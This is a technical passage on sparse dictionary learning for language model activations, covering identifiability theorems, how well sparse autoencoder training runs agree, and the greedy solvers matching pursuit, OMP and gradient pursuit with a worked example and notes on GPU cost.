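for every $z$ with at most $s$ non-zero weights. In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. If $\delta_{2k}<1$, it can't send the difference of two distinct $k$-sparse codes to zero, so the codes are unique. It also puts a limit on the damage from noise. If two $k$-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation to within an error $\eta$, they differ by at most $2\eta/\sqrt{1-\delta_{2k}}$. When $\delta_{2k}$ is small enough, minimising the L1 norm finds the right code. Greedy solvers have a recovery condition of their own, which the next section gives.

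Nobody can check this property directly on a large dictionary either, but random dictionaries have it with high probability once the number of dimensions is of order $k\ln(m/k)$. The previous section used the same formula for nonlinear recovery, with its unknown constant set to one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the sizes of synthetic problems and found that recovery changed sharply when the constant was about 2. If that held for a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, roughly 250 could be active at once. However, learned atoms are not random, and one cluster of near-duplicates is enough to break the property.

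All of these conditions allow weights of either sign. If weights must be non-negative, codes can be unique even where the conditions fail. For example, two-atom non-negative codes are unique for the three directions at 120 degrees. Their spark is also 3, but their only linear dependence, up to scaling, is $d_1+d_2+d_3=0$, so two codes for the same vector can differ only by adding the same number to all three weights. Adding a positive number to a two-atom code makes all three weights positive, so the code no longer uses two atoms, and adding a negative number makes the unused atom's weight negative.

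### Recovering the dictionary from data

So far the dictionary was fixed and correct. With real activations it is unknown too, and without sparsity there would be no hope of finding it. For any invertible $m\times m$ matrix $M$,

$$Dz=(DM)(M^{-1}z),$$

so the dictionary $DM$ fits the data exactly as well as $D$. Sparsity helps because $M^{-1}z$ usually has many more non-zero weights than $z$. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, show that for $k<m$ the only invertible matrices that keep *every* $k$-sparse vector $k$-sparse are those that reorder its entries and rescale them. Those two changes are harmless, since the order of the atoms is arbitrary and a rescaled atom points along the same line. A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it up to these changes.

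Their main result covers finite data sets. Suppose $x_i=Dz_i$ exactly, every $z_i$ is $k$-sparse, and $\operatorname{spark}(D)>2k$. With enough suitably varied samples, any other dictionary $D'$ of $m$ atoms that reproduces all of them with $k$-sparse codes $z_i'$ must satisfy

$$D=D'PS\qquad\text{and}\qquad z_i'=PSz_i ,$$

where $P$ is a permutation matrix and $S$ is an invertible diagonal matrix. The result doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. Any method that reaches perfect reconstruction at the right sparsity has found the true dictionary.

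The proof compares the subspaces spanned by atoms of the two dictionaries. For $k=2$, samples in which atoms 1 and 2 are active lie in the plane spanned by those atoms. If there are enough such samples, some must also share a support in the other dictionary, so two of its atoms span the same plane. The same holds for atoms 1 and 3. The two planes intersect only in the line through atom 1. Because the other dictionary has only $m$ atoms to span all the planes, one of those atoms must lie on that line.

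This argument needs samples from every pair, or in general from every set of $k$ atoms. Drawing $k+1$ random samples from each set is enough, which makes

$$(k+1)\binom mk$$

samples in all. For 16,384 atoms with ten active, that is about $4\times10^{36}$. Hillar and Sommer say that computer experiments succeed with less data than their estimates. They also leave noise to future work.

Noise is the subject of Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*. They study the L1 objective that practical algorithms minimise,

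$$F(D)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min_{z}\Bigl(\tfrac12\|x_i-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1\Bigr),$$

and prove that, with high probability, it has a local minimum $\hat D$ close to the true dictionary, $\|\hat D-D\|_F<r$. The distance is the root of the summed squared differences between all entries of the two matrices. Without noise, a small enough $\lambda$ makes $r$ as small as desired. With noise and overlapping atoms, the proof can't push $r$ below a certain floor however much data there is. The number of samples must be of order $dm^3$, which is far fewer than one for every support.

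They use cumulative coherence, $\mu_k$, instead of the spark, and require $\mu_k\le\tfrac14$. Cumulative coherence is the largest total overlap between one atom and any $k$ others. When atoms vastly outnumber dimensions, $\mu_k$ is at least about $k/\sqrt d$, so in 4,096 dimensions the condition allows at most about 16 active atoms.

| | Hillar and Sommer | Gribonval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
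| Supports | $k+1$ samples from every set of $k$ atoms | every set of $k$ atoms equally likely |
| Weights | independent random draws between 0 and 1 | uncorrelated, with uncorrelated signs, and never close to zero |
| Noise | none | bounded, uncorrelated with the weights and small beside the smallest weight; a few outliers allowed |
| Dictionary | spark above $2k$ | cumulative coherence of at most ¼ |
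| Conclusion | any exact $k$-sparse solution is the true one | a local minimum lies near the true one |

The second conclusion guarantees only a local minimum near the true dictionary, which may not be the global minimum. Other local minima can exist, and an algorithm that starts elsewhere may never come near this one. The first conclusion applies to every perfect solution but gives no way of finding one.

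### Real activations

Language model activations break most of these assumptions. Features are correlated, so some combinations are common and nearly all the others never occur in any text. The planar atoms show what follows. Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ belong to a much larger dictionary, in more dimensions, but are only ever active together, with varying positive weights $z_1$ and $z_2$. Then

$$z_1a_1+z_2a_2=(z_1+0.6z_2)\,a_1+0.8z_2\,a_3 .$$

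A dictionary with $a_3$ in place of $a_2$ fits every sample just as well, with two positive weights each time, so the data determine only the plane. A few samples with $a_2$ active alone would distinguish the two dictionaries, because they need one atom in the first and two in the second. The features must sometimes appear apart, but they don't have to be independent, and Gribonval and colleagues stress that their weights don't have to be either.

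SAE codes also violate the conditions on signs. Their weights are never negative, so the signs can't be uncorrelated, and the theorem for noisy data doesn't cover them as it stands.

No one knows the right $m$ or $k$ for a language model either. Hillar and Sommer compare dictionaries with the same number of atoms and the same sparsity limit. A learned dictionary that is larger than the true one can include an extra atom for a frequent pair of features, which makes the code for that pair sparser than the true code. The amount of data is also a concern, though a smaller one. For 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, $dm^3$ is about $3.5\times10^{13}$, more than 4,000 times the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used. However, the theorem's constant is unknown, and the theorem may require far more data than is necessary.

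The theorems therefore don't guarantee that dictionary learning on a language model will find the true features. They don't rule it out either, because all their conditions on the data are only sufficient. Researchers can at least train the same SAE twice on a real model and compare the results.

### How far two training runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on the sixth MLP of the small language model Pythia 160M. The SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. An algorithm then paired the atoms of the two SAEs one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. An atom counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner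 with a similarity of at least 0.7.

By this standard, the two runs shared 42% of their atoms. SAEs with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's atoms had no match in any of the other eight runs.

Agreement between runs fell when Paulo and Belrose made the dictionary larger or allowed more active atoms, and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier reports were more encouraging, perhaps because of such differences in setup. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes training as robust across two seeds, and other work on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty, found that runs shared over 90% of their atoms.

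Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss function's many local minima, and conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than *the* list of features. That seems right for SAEs as people train them, but the true dictionary could still be identifiable. Hillar and Sommer's theorem covers only solutions that reconstruct the data perfectly, which SAEs never do, so differences between SAEs don't contradict it. Two runs can also end in different local minima even when the objective has a unique best solution.

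The two runs may also both be right. If the network has many more features than the SAE has atoms, each run may have found a different subset of them. Some unmatched atoms look meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test scored that description 0.865 out of 1. The atom it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words. But such descriptions are weak evidence of a real feature, since SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can also yield plausible ones.

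The nine runs allow a rough check of this idea. If every run picked its atoms at random from one pool of equally findable features, an atom would have no match in a given other run with probability 0.58, and no match in any of the eight others with probability $0.58^8$, or about 1%. The actual figure was 35%, so if there is a pool, some of its features appear in almost every run and others rarely appear. The drop in agreement for larger dictionaries is also some evidence against the idea, because a larger selection should cover more of the pool. But larger dictionaries might need longer training, or reach further into a long tail of rare features.

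Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the split directly in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on the residual stream of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other runs contained a close match for each atom. The matching threshold was again 0.7, but they applied it only to decoder vectors. The average atom reappeared in about 75% of runs. Most atoms recurred either almost every time or almost never, and the first group was larger.

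The unstable atoms, those that reappeared in at most 5% of runs, mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings more than three times as often. Deleting unstable atoms from the codes hurt reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than deleting stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable atoms to make up for their lower frequency.

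They then asked whether the unstable atoms of different runs at least occupy the same region of activation space, as in the example with $a_2$ and $a_3$, where the atoms can vary only within a fixed plane. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable atoms also captured those of other runs well. In a synthetic model with low-dimensional groups of features, SAEs also recovered the subspace without recovering the individual features. These results support the view that many disagreements between runs are different descriptions of the same thing. But the region is large. Its effective dimension was 59–65% of the full 768, and any two subspaces of that size must overlap in more than a hundred dimensions. A classifier trained to pick out one run's unstable atoms from their directions did almost as well on another run's, which is better evidence that the atoms share a region.

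Agreement between runs is weak evidence if the runs weren't independent, and Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its earlier Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Independent runs can also share a bias. Suppose the true atoms are $a_1$ and $a_3$, always active together, and the weight of $a_3$ is never more than four thirds that of $a_1$. Every sample then lies between $a_1$ and $a_2$, and coding it with those two atoms gives a lower L1 penalty than coding it with the true pair. The penalty would push every run away from $a_3$, so the runs could agree perfectly on the wrong atom.

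## Matching pursuit, orthogonal matching pursuit and gradient pursuit

Greedy algorithms for sparse approximation build the support one atom at a time, because there are too many possible supports to try them all. They track the residual, $r=x-Dz$, which is the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained. (This is different from a transformer's residual stream.) At each step, they pick the atom that best matches the residual and then update the weights. Matching pursuit, orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) and gradient pursuit pick atoms by the same rule but update the weights differently.

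### Three ways to update the weights

All three algorithms start with a code of zeros, an empty support $S$ and $r=x$. They then repeat four steps until the code has enough atoms or the residual is small enough:

1. Compute the inner product of every atom with the residual, $g=D^\top r$.
2. Find the atom $i$ with the largest $|g_i|$ and add it to $S$.
3. Update the weights of the atoms in $S$.
4. Recompute the residual.

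The selection rule picks the atom that reduces the squared error most on its own. Adding $w$ to the weight of atom $i$, which has length one, changes the squared error from $\|r\|_2^2$ to $\|r\|_2^2-2wg_i+w^2$. The best choice, $w=g_i$, lowers the error by $g_i^2$, so the reduction is greatest for the atom with the largest inner product.

Matching pursuit makes exactly this change and no other:

$$z_i\leftarrow z_i+g_i,\qquad r\leftarrow r-g_i\,d_i .$$

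Mallat and Zhang brought matching pursuit to signal processing in 1993. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) traces it to a statistical method called projection pursuit regression. Matching pursuit's weakness is that each new residual is perpendicular only to the atom just used. When atoms overlap, adding one makes the weights of the earlier ones wrong, and the algorithm can correct them only by picking those atoms again.

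OMP refits all the weights after each selection. With $D_S$ for the matrix of chosen atoms, it solves the least-squares problem

$$z_S=\arg\min_{w}\|x-D_Sw\|_2^2 .$$

The residual is then perpendicular to every chosen atom, so its inner product with each of them is zero. OMP therefore never picks the same atom twice, and it reaches a residual of zero after at most $d$ steps. However, it must solve a new least-squares problem at every step.

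Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Gradient Pursuits*, replaced the refit with a single step of gradient descent. Half the squared error, as a function of the weights on $S$, has the gradient

$$\nabla_{z_S}\,\tfrac12\|x-D_Sz_S\|_2^2=-D_S^\top r .$$

The downhill direction is therefore $D_S^\top r$, which consists of the entries of $g$ that belong to chosen atoms. Every greedy algorithm already computes $g$ to select an atom, so finding the gradient requires no extra computation.

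The length of the step has an exact formula too. Let $g_S$ be the vector $g$ with all entries outside $S$ set to zero, and let $c=Dg_S$ be the change in the reconstruction when the weights move by $g_S$. A step of size $a$ leaves the residual $r-ac$, whose squared length is

$$\|r-ac\|_2^2=r\cdot r-2a\,(r\cdot c)+a^2\,(c\cdot c).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

$$a=\frac{r\cdot c}{c\cdot c},$$

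and this step lowers the squared error by $(r\cdot c)^2/(c\cdot c)$. Gradient pursuit then sets $z\leftarrow z+a\,g_S$ and $r\leftarrow r-a\,c$. There is no learning rate to tune.

### Non-negative weights

SAE codes have no negative weights, so researchers modify gradient pursuit when they run it on an SAE's dictionary. They select the atom with the largest inner product instead of the largest absolute inner product, and they set any negative weights to zero after each gradient step. They must then recompute the residual from the clipped weights.

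The first section's example of three directions 120 degrees apart shows why the sign matters. When features 1 and 2 are both present with weight 1, the inner product with atom 3 is −1. This is the largest in absolute value, so the original rule selects atom 3 and gives it a weight of −1. Since $-d_3=d_1+d_2$, the reconstruction is perfect and the algorithm stops, reporting feature 3, which is absent, and missing features 1 and 2. The non-negative rule selects atoms 1 and 2 instead.

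### A worked example

Take four atoms in three dimensions,

$$d_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0),\quad d_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,0,1),\quad d_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(0,1,1),\quad d_4=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1,0),$$

and the true code $(3,2,1,0)$. The activation is $x=(5,4,3)/\sqrt2$, with a squared length of 25. Atoms 1, 2 and 3 have inner products of 0.5 with one another. Atom 4 is perpendicular to atom 1 and has inner products of 0.5 with atom 2 and −0.5 with atom 3.

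The atoms' inner products with $x$ are 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 0.5, so every method starts with atom 1 and gives it a weight of 4.5. This weight is too high because it includes part of what atoms 2 and 3 contributed. The squared error falls to $25-4.5^2=4.75$, and the inner products with the new residual are 0, 1.75, 1.25 and 0.5.

All three methods now select atom 2. Matching pursuit gives it a weight of 1.75 and leaves atom 1 at 4.5. Gradient pursuit does the same because the gradient entry for atom 1 is zero at this point. These two methods always agree for the first two steps unless clipping changes a weight. OMP refits both weights and gets 3.33 for atom 1 and 2.33 for atom 2.

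The methods diverge at the third step. For matching pursuit and gradient pursuit, the inner products are now −0.875, 0, 0.375 and −0.375. The first is negative because atom 1 has too much weight. Under the non-negative rule, both methods select atom 3. Matching pursuit adds 0.375 to atom 3's weight and leaves atom 1 unchanged. Gradient pursuit moves along $(-0.875,\,0,\,0.375,\,0)$, which reduces atom 1's weight while adding atom 3. Since $r\cdot c=0.906$ and $c\cdot c=0.578$, the step size is 1.57. The new weights are $4.5-1.57\times0.875=3.13$ for atom 1 and $1.57\times0.375=0.59$ for atom 3. OMP also selects atom 3, and its refit returns the true code.

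| After step | Matching pursuit | Gradient pursuit | OMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: weights | (4.5, 0, 0, 0) | (4.5, 0, 0, 0) | (4.5, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1: squared error | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 2: weights | (4.5, 1.75, 0, 0) | (4.5, 1.75, 0, 0) | (3.33, 2.33, 0, 0) |
| 2: squared error | 1.69 | 1.69 | 0.67 |
| 3: weights | (4.5, 1.75, 0.375, 0) | (3.13, 1.75, 0.59, 0) | (3, 2, 1, 0) |
| 3: squared error | 1.55 | 0.27 | 0 |

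No weight became negative, so clipping had no effect. The zero error does not show that OMP found the intended code, because any three linearly independent atoms can reconstruct any vector in three dimensions. For example, the code $(3,0,3,2)$ is equally exact and sparse. OMP found the intended code by selecting the right atoms, which required the sign rule. Before the third step, the residual's inner products with atoms 3 and 4 were 0.67 and −0.67, so the original rule, which compares absolute values, would have produced a tie.

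### Picking the same atom again

In this example, the error of non-negative matching pursuit stays at 1.55 after the third step, because no remaining inner product between an atom and the residual is positive and so the algorithm has no atom to add.

Gradient pursuit can continue because its residual still has positive inner products with the first three atoms. The largest is 0.47, with atom 3, so a fourth step selects atom 3 again. The support stays the same, but another gradient step changes all three weights, to 3.24, 1.96 and 0.84, and the squared error drops to 0.04.

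Blumensath and Davies advise against forbidding such repeats. A large inner product between the residual and an atom already in the support means that the weights are still far from their least-squares values, so the algorithm should improve them before it extends the support. In their tests, forcing a new atom at each step made exact recovery of the support less likely. With repeats allowed, $n$ steps can produce fewer than $n$ active atoms.

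In the worked example, the original rule would select atom 1 again at the third step, because its entry, −0.875, is the largest in absolute value. Matching pursuit would then lower atom 1's weight to 3.625 and select atom 3 next. It eventually reaches a good code, but slowly, because it corrects one weight at a time.

### Conjugate directions

A gradient step can partly undo the progress of earlier steps, and conjugate directions avoid this. Two directions in the space of weights are conjugate if the changes they make to the reconstruction are perpendicular. A step along one then leaves the best step along the other unchanged.

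Blumensath and Davies showed that if each new direction is conjugate to *all* the earlier ones, one step per atom solves the least-squares problem exactly. This gives another implementation of OMP, which takes about as much computation as the existing ones. The algorithm has to store all its earlier directions, because conjugacy with the last one doesn't guarantee conjugacy with the rest. That guarantee holds when conjugate gradients solve a problem of fixed size, but here every new atom adds a dimension.

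Their approximate version uses only the last one. If $p$ was the previous direction and $c_p=Dp$ its effect on the reconstruction, the new direction is

$$g_S+b\,p,\qquad b=-\frac{c_p\cdot Dg_S}{c_p\cdot c_p}.$$

In the four-atom example, the approximate method matches OMP at the second step, with weights of 3.33 and 2.33, because it has only one earlier direction to account for. After the third step, its weights are 3.45, 2.09 and 0.73, and its squared error of 0.18 is between those of gradient pursuit and OMP.

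At first, the approximate version needed one more multiplication by the dictionary per step than plain gradient pursuit and had no convergence proof. Blumensath and Davies fixed both problems in *Stagewise Weak Gradient Pursuits* (2009). The effect of the new direction on the reconstruction is $Dg_S+b\,c_p$, and $c_p$ is already known from the previous step, so the extra multiplication is unnecessary. They also proved that, from the same starting point, a step in the conjugate direction reduces the error at least as much as a gradient step.

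### How fast the error falls

For plain gradient pursuit, Blumensath and Davies proved that the squared error shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step:

$$\|r_{\text{new}}\|_2^2\ \le\ \Bigl(1-\frac{\omega}{\|D\|^2}\Bigr)\|r\|_2^2 .$$

For every vector $v$, some atom has a squared inner product with $v$ of at least $\omega\|v\|^2$, so $\omega$ measures how well the atoms cover the space. The squared norm $\|D\|^2$ is the largest factor by which the dictionary can multiply the squared length of a code.

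In the proof, each step lowers the squared error by at least $\|g_S\|_2^2/\|D\|^2$ because $r\cdot c=\|g_S\|_2^2$ and $c\cdot c\le\|D\|^2\|g_S\|_2^2$. The support always contains the atom with the largest inner product, so $\|g_S\|_2^2$ is at least $\omega\|r\|_2^2$. Clipping negative weights changes the step, so the theorem doesn't cover the non-negative version.

The bound guarantees convergence but doesn't show that it is fast. For a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, $\omega$ can't be much above 0.007, because that is typically the squared cosine between a random vector and its closest atom, and $\|D\|^2$ is at least 244, the ratio of atoms to dimensions. The guaranteed reduction is then at most about 0.003% per step. Matching pursuit has a better bound, with a corresponding factor of $1-\omega$, but gradient pursuit did better in nearly all of the paper's experiments.

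Their 2009 paper explains why one gradient step does so well. Compare the squared error with the lowest value that the chosen atoms allow. A single gradient step leaves at most

$$\Bigl(\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}\Bigr)^2$$

of the excess, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $D_S^\top D_S$. If the chosen atoms are nearly perpendicular, $\kappa$ is close to 1 and the gradient step is almost as good as a full refit. In the worked example the three atoms overlap a lot and $\kappa$ is 4, so the bound is 36%. The third step actually left 16% of the excess, 0.27 out of 1.69. Strongly overlapping atoms make $\kappa$ large, and gradient pursuit then needs repeated steps to come close to OMP.

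On some dictionaries, matching pursuit converges much more slowly than OMP. If $x$ is a sum of atoms whose weights have a bounded L1 norm, the error of OMP after $n$ steps is at most of order $n^{-1/2}$ for every dictionary. *Optimal Convergence Rates for the Orthogonal Greedy Algorithm* (2021) described the precise rate for matching pursuit as an open problem, though it was known to be considerably slower. Klusowski and Siegel (2023), in *Sharp Convergence Rates for Matching Pursuit*, settled the problem by constructing a dictionary on which the error falls only about as fast as $n^{-0.182}$. At those rates, halving the error takes four times as many steps with OMP and about 45 times as many with matching pursuit. Their dictionary is a worst case. Gribonval and Vandergheynst (2006), in *On the exponential convergence of matching pursuits in quasi-incoherent dictionaries*, showed that the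 error of matching pursuit can fall exponentially when the atoms overlap little.

### When greedy selection finds the right atoms

A small error doesn't guarantee the right support. Tropp gave a condition that does. Let $T$ be the true support of an activation that is an exact sum of its atoms. For each atom $d_j$ outside $T$, let $w^{(j)}$ be the least-squares weights with which the atoms in $T$ best approximate it. The exact recovery condition is

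$$\max_{j\notin T}\ \|w^{(j)}\|_1<1 .$$

If this condition holds, OMP selects an atom from $T$ at every step and finds the exact code after $k$ steps, where $k$ is the number of atoms in $T$. Minimising the L1 norm also finds the exact code under the same condition.

The argument is short. As long as OMP has selected only atoms from $T$, the residual is a combination of atoms in $T$. The part of $d_j$ that those atoms can't approximate is perpendicular to the residual, so

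$$|d_j\cdot r|=\Bigl|\sum_{i\in T}w^{(j)}_i\,(d_i\cdot r)\Bigr|\ \le\ \|w^{(j)}\|_1\,\max_{i\in T}|d_i\cdot r| .$$

If the L1 norm is below 1, atom $j$ has a smaller inner product with the residual than the best atom in $T$, so the algorithm doesn't select it. This argument depends only on the selection rule and on the residual staying in the span of $T$, so matching pursuit and gradient pursuit also stay within the true support. They may need more than $k$ steps because they can select the same atom more than once.

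The condition covers every choice of weights on $T$, so a particular code can be recoverable even when the condition fails. In the worked example, atom 4 equals atom 2 minus atom 3, so its weights are 0, 1 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 2, so the condition fails, but non-negative OMP still found the code.

Nobody knows the true support in advance, so Tropp also derived a test that uses only the mutual coherence $\mu$. The exact recovery condition holds for every support of $k$ atoms if

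$$k<\tfrac12\Bigl(1+\frac1\mu\Bigr).$$

This is the same restrictive inequality that guaranteed unique codes in the previous section. Blumensath and Davies give another sufficient condition in terms of the restricted isometry constant, $\delta_{k+1}<1/(\sqrt k+1)$. With 100 active atoms, the constant must be below about 0.09. A random dictionary needs on the order of $k^2\ln(m/k)$ dimensions to satisfy this condition, or about 92,000 for a million atoms if the unknown constant factor is one.

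Both conditions guarantee success even for the worst possible activation. If the dictionary is random and OMP only has to succeed with high probability on a single code chosen independently of the dictionary, on the order of $k\ln m$ dimensions are enough. For the same numbers, this is about 1,400 dimensions, again with the constant set to one. If learned atoms behaved like random ones, language models could well be in the range where greedy selection usually works but is not guaranteed to.

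### Strongly correlated atoms

Learned atoms can overlap much more than random ones, and greedy selection then goes wrong in a predictable way. Consider three atoms:

$$b_1=(1,0,0),\quad b_2=(0,1,0),\quad b_3=\tfrac13(2,2,1).$$

Suppose the activation is $b_1+b_2=(1,1,0)$. Its inner products with the atoms are 1, 1 and 1.33, so all three methods select $b_3$ first, although it isn't part of the code. Because $b_3$ resembles both true atoms, it matches their sum better than either of them does. The exact recovery condition fails here because the best approximation of $b_3$ by the other two atoms has weights of ⅔ each, which add up to 1.33.

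At the second step $b_1$ and $b_2$ tie. If OMP takes $b_1$, the refit gives weights of 0.2 on $b_1$ and 1.2 on $b_3$, with a squared error of 0.2, whereas the correct pair of atoms would give zero error. A third step adds $b_2$, and the refit then gives weights of 1, 1 and 0 on $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, so OMP recovers the true code if it is allowed one more atom than that code uses. Non-negative matching pursuit doesn't recover it. It adds 0.11 each of $b_1$ and $b_2$, then stops with 1.33 still on $b_3$ because no atom has a positive inner product with the residual.

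The outcome depends on the weights. For $z_1b_1+z_2b_2$ with both weights positive, the inner product with $b_3$ is $\tfrac23(z_1+z_2)$, which exceeds the larger weight exactly when the smaller weight is more than half of the larger one. If one feature is more than twice as strong as the other, OMP picks the stronger one first, then the weaker one.

Random dictionaries show a similar effect. In 2009, Blumensath and Davies compared greedy methods with L1 minimisation on codes with two kinds of weights. When the weights followed a normal distribution, so that their sizes varied widely, OMP recovered the exact support more often than L1 minimisation. When every weight was 1 or −1, the greedy methods did worse, while L1 minimisation is known to be insensitive to the distribution of the weights. In both experiments, they let the greedy methods select twice as many atoms as the true code had and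 then kept only the largest weights. Selecting extra atoms lets a refit shrink the weight of a wrongly chosen atom, as happened to $b_3$.

Tropp proved that if codes with $k$ atoms are unique but the exact recovery condition fails for a support, then OMP picks a wrong atom at the first step for some activations built from that support. Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011), in *Sparse recovery conditions for Orthogonal Least Squares*, showed that some dictionaries contain supports that OMP never recovers, whatever the weights. L1 minimisation also fails in this way for some supports.

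### The 2008 experiments

Blumensath and Davies tested average performance with random dictionaries of 256 atoms in 128 dimensions. They drew the atoms uniformly from the unit sphere and the weights from a normal distribution, and varied the number of active atoms.

With 64 active atoms, none of the methods could find the exact support. Gradient pursuit and its approximate conjugate version still reduced the error nearly as well as OMP, while matching pursuit did markedly worse. One approximate conjugate step per atom worked better than two gradient steps. With only 12 active atoms, every method usually found the right support. OMP needed 12 steps to reduce the error to practically zero, the two gradient methods needed slightly more, and matching pursuit needed almost 100.

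They also counted how often each method found exactly the right support over 10,000 runs, stopping each method once it had selected as many atoms as the true code contained. Matching pursuit succeeded in 90% of runs only when the codes had fewer than 20 active atoms. Approximate conjugate gradient pursuit reached that rate with up to 28 active atoms, and OMP with even more. The coherence condition is too strict to predict these results. For a random dictionary of this size, $\mu$ is typically around 0.37, so the condition guarantees recovery only for codes with a single atom.

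In one of two larger tests with structured dictionaries, the task was to remove noise from 2.5 seconds of a jazz recording, a vector of 110,592 numbers. A standard implementation of OMP would have needed about 47 gigabytes of memory, so the test included only methods that needed less. Gradient pursuit reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 22.2 decibels, against 21.9 for matching pursuit, and used fewer atoms.

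The other test reconstructed a standard test image for magnetic resonance imaging from a fraction of its Fourier coefficients, with a code of 4,000 atoms. The approximate conjugate version recovered the image once it had somewhat more than 15% of the measurements. Gradient pursuit needed more, and matching pursuit failed throughout the tested range. Matching pursuit took 3.4 times as long as gradient pursuit because it needed around 12,000 steps to select 4,000 different atoms. OMP took 3.2 times as long as gradient pursuit, and the approximate conjugate version took 1.5 times as long. The fastest L1 solvers took only 0.4 times as long as gradient pursuit, but they needed more measurements than OMP to recover the image.

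These results favour gradient pursuit over matching pursuit quite clearly. They are weaker evidence about how the methods compare on SAE dictionaries, whose atoms are neither random nor part of a fast transform. In an SAE dictionary, a cluster of similar atoms can also cause any greedy method to select the wrong ones.

### Cost and GPUs

Every method multiplies by $D^\top$ once per step to get the inner products, then searches through all $m$ atoms. The table, adapted from Blumensath and Davies, lists what else each method needs when it selects its $n$th atom. QR and Cholesky are standard ways to update a least-squares solution when an atom joins the support.

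| Method | Extra computation | Extra numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | $d$ operations | none |
| OMP with QR | $2nd+3d$ operations | $nd+\tfrac12n(n+1)$ |
| OMP with Cholesky | 2 dictionary multiplications, $3n^2+2d$ operations | $\tfrac12n(n+1)$ |
| Gradient pursuit | 1 dictionary multiplication, $n+3d$ operations | $d$ |
| Approximate conjugate gradient pursuit | 2 dictionary multiplications, $2n+4d$ operations | $d$ |

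The improvement of 2009 brought the last row down to one dictionary multiplication.

In signal processing the dictionary is often a fast transform, so multiplying by it takes little compute and the storage for OMP becomes the bottleneck. An SAE's dictionary is an ordinary dense matrix. With 16,384 atoms, multiplying by it takes about $16{,}384\,d$ operations, while updating a QR factorisation for the 50th atom takes only about $100\,d$. By this count, gradient pursuit saves hardly any arithmetic over OMP on such a dictionary, and a version that performs its second multiplication with the full matrix does more arithmetic than OMP.

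The advantage of gradient pursuit is that it suits graphics processing units (GPUs), which are fastest when they apply the same large matrix multiplication to many inputs at once. All activations share the same dictionary matrix $D$, even though their supports differ. For a batch of activations, one multiplication gives the inner products of all residuals with all atoms. The program picks the largest entry for each activation, sets the entries outside each support to zero, and multiplies by the dictionary again to get every $c$. Two dot products per activation give the step sizes.

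OMP solves a separate small least-squares problem for each activation, with its own selection of columns. GPUs do this inefficiently because they have to gather scattered columns and compute many small factorisations. For a code of 50 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, QR also stores about 206,000 extra numbers per activation, compared with 4,096 for gradient pursuit. Cholesky stores only 1,275, but it still requires solving separate triangular systems for each activation.

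Even on a GPU, greedy methods have to take their steps in sequence. A code with 50 atoms takes at least 50 steps of gradient pursuit, or about 100 large matrix multiplications, where an SAE encoder needs one. Selecting several atoms at a time can reduce the number of steps. In their 2009 paper, Blumensath and Davies select every atom whose inner product is at least $\alpha$ times the largest one, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and then take one conjugate step for all of them. On the magnetic resonance image, selecting one atom at a time ($\alpha=1$) took 4,087 steps and 26 minutes. With $\alpha=0.7$, the method took 214 steps and 82 seconds, and the reconstruction was just as good. With $\alpha=0.5$, it took 51 steps, but the quality fell from about 300 decibels to 59.

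When $\alpha$ is very small, the method selects nearly all its atoms in the first step, based on their inner products with the activation itself. An SAE whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder selects its atoms the same way.

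## Solving for the code versus predicting it with an encoder

Greedy solvers build a code one atom at a time. Another family of solvers adjusts all the weights at once and relies on a penalty to keep most of them at zero. For a fixed dictionary, these solvers minimise

$$F(z)=\tfrac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

This is the loss of a 2023 SAE for a single activation, apart from the factor ½, which only rescales $\lambda$. The function is convex, so it has no bad local minima. The first step of the standard method for minimising it is an SAE encoder, so we can describe quite precisely what an encoder leaves out.

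### ISTA and FISTA

The squared error is awkward to minimise because overlapping atoms tie the weights together. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) replaces it at every step with a simpler function that lies above it and touches it at the current code $z$. With $g=D^\top(x-Dz)$ for the atoms' inner products with the residual, that function is

$$\tfrac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2-g\cdot(z'-z)+\tfrac1{2\eta}\|z'-z\|_2^2 .$$

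It lies above the squared error whenever the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/\|D\|^2$, and it treats each weight separately. After adding the penalty, the best new weight $z'_i$ minimises

$$\tfrac1{2\eta}(z'_i-u_i)^2+\lambda|z'_i|,\qquad u=z+\eta g .$$

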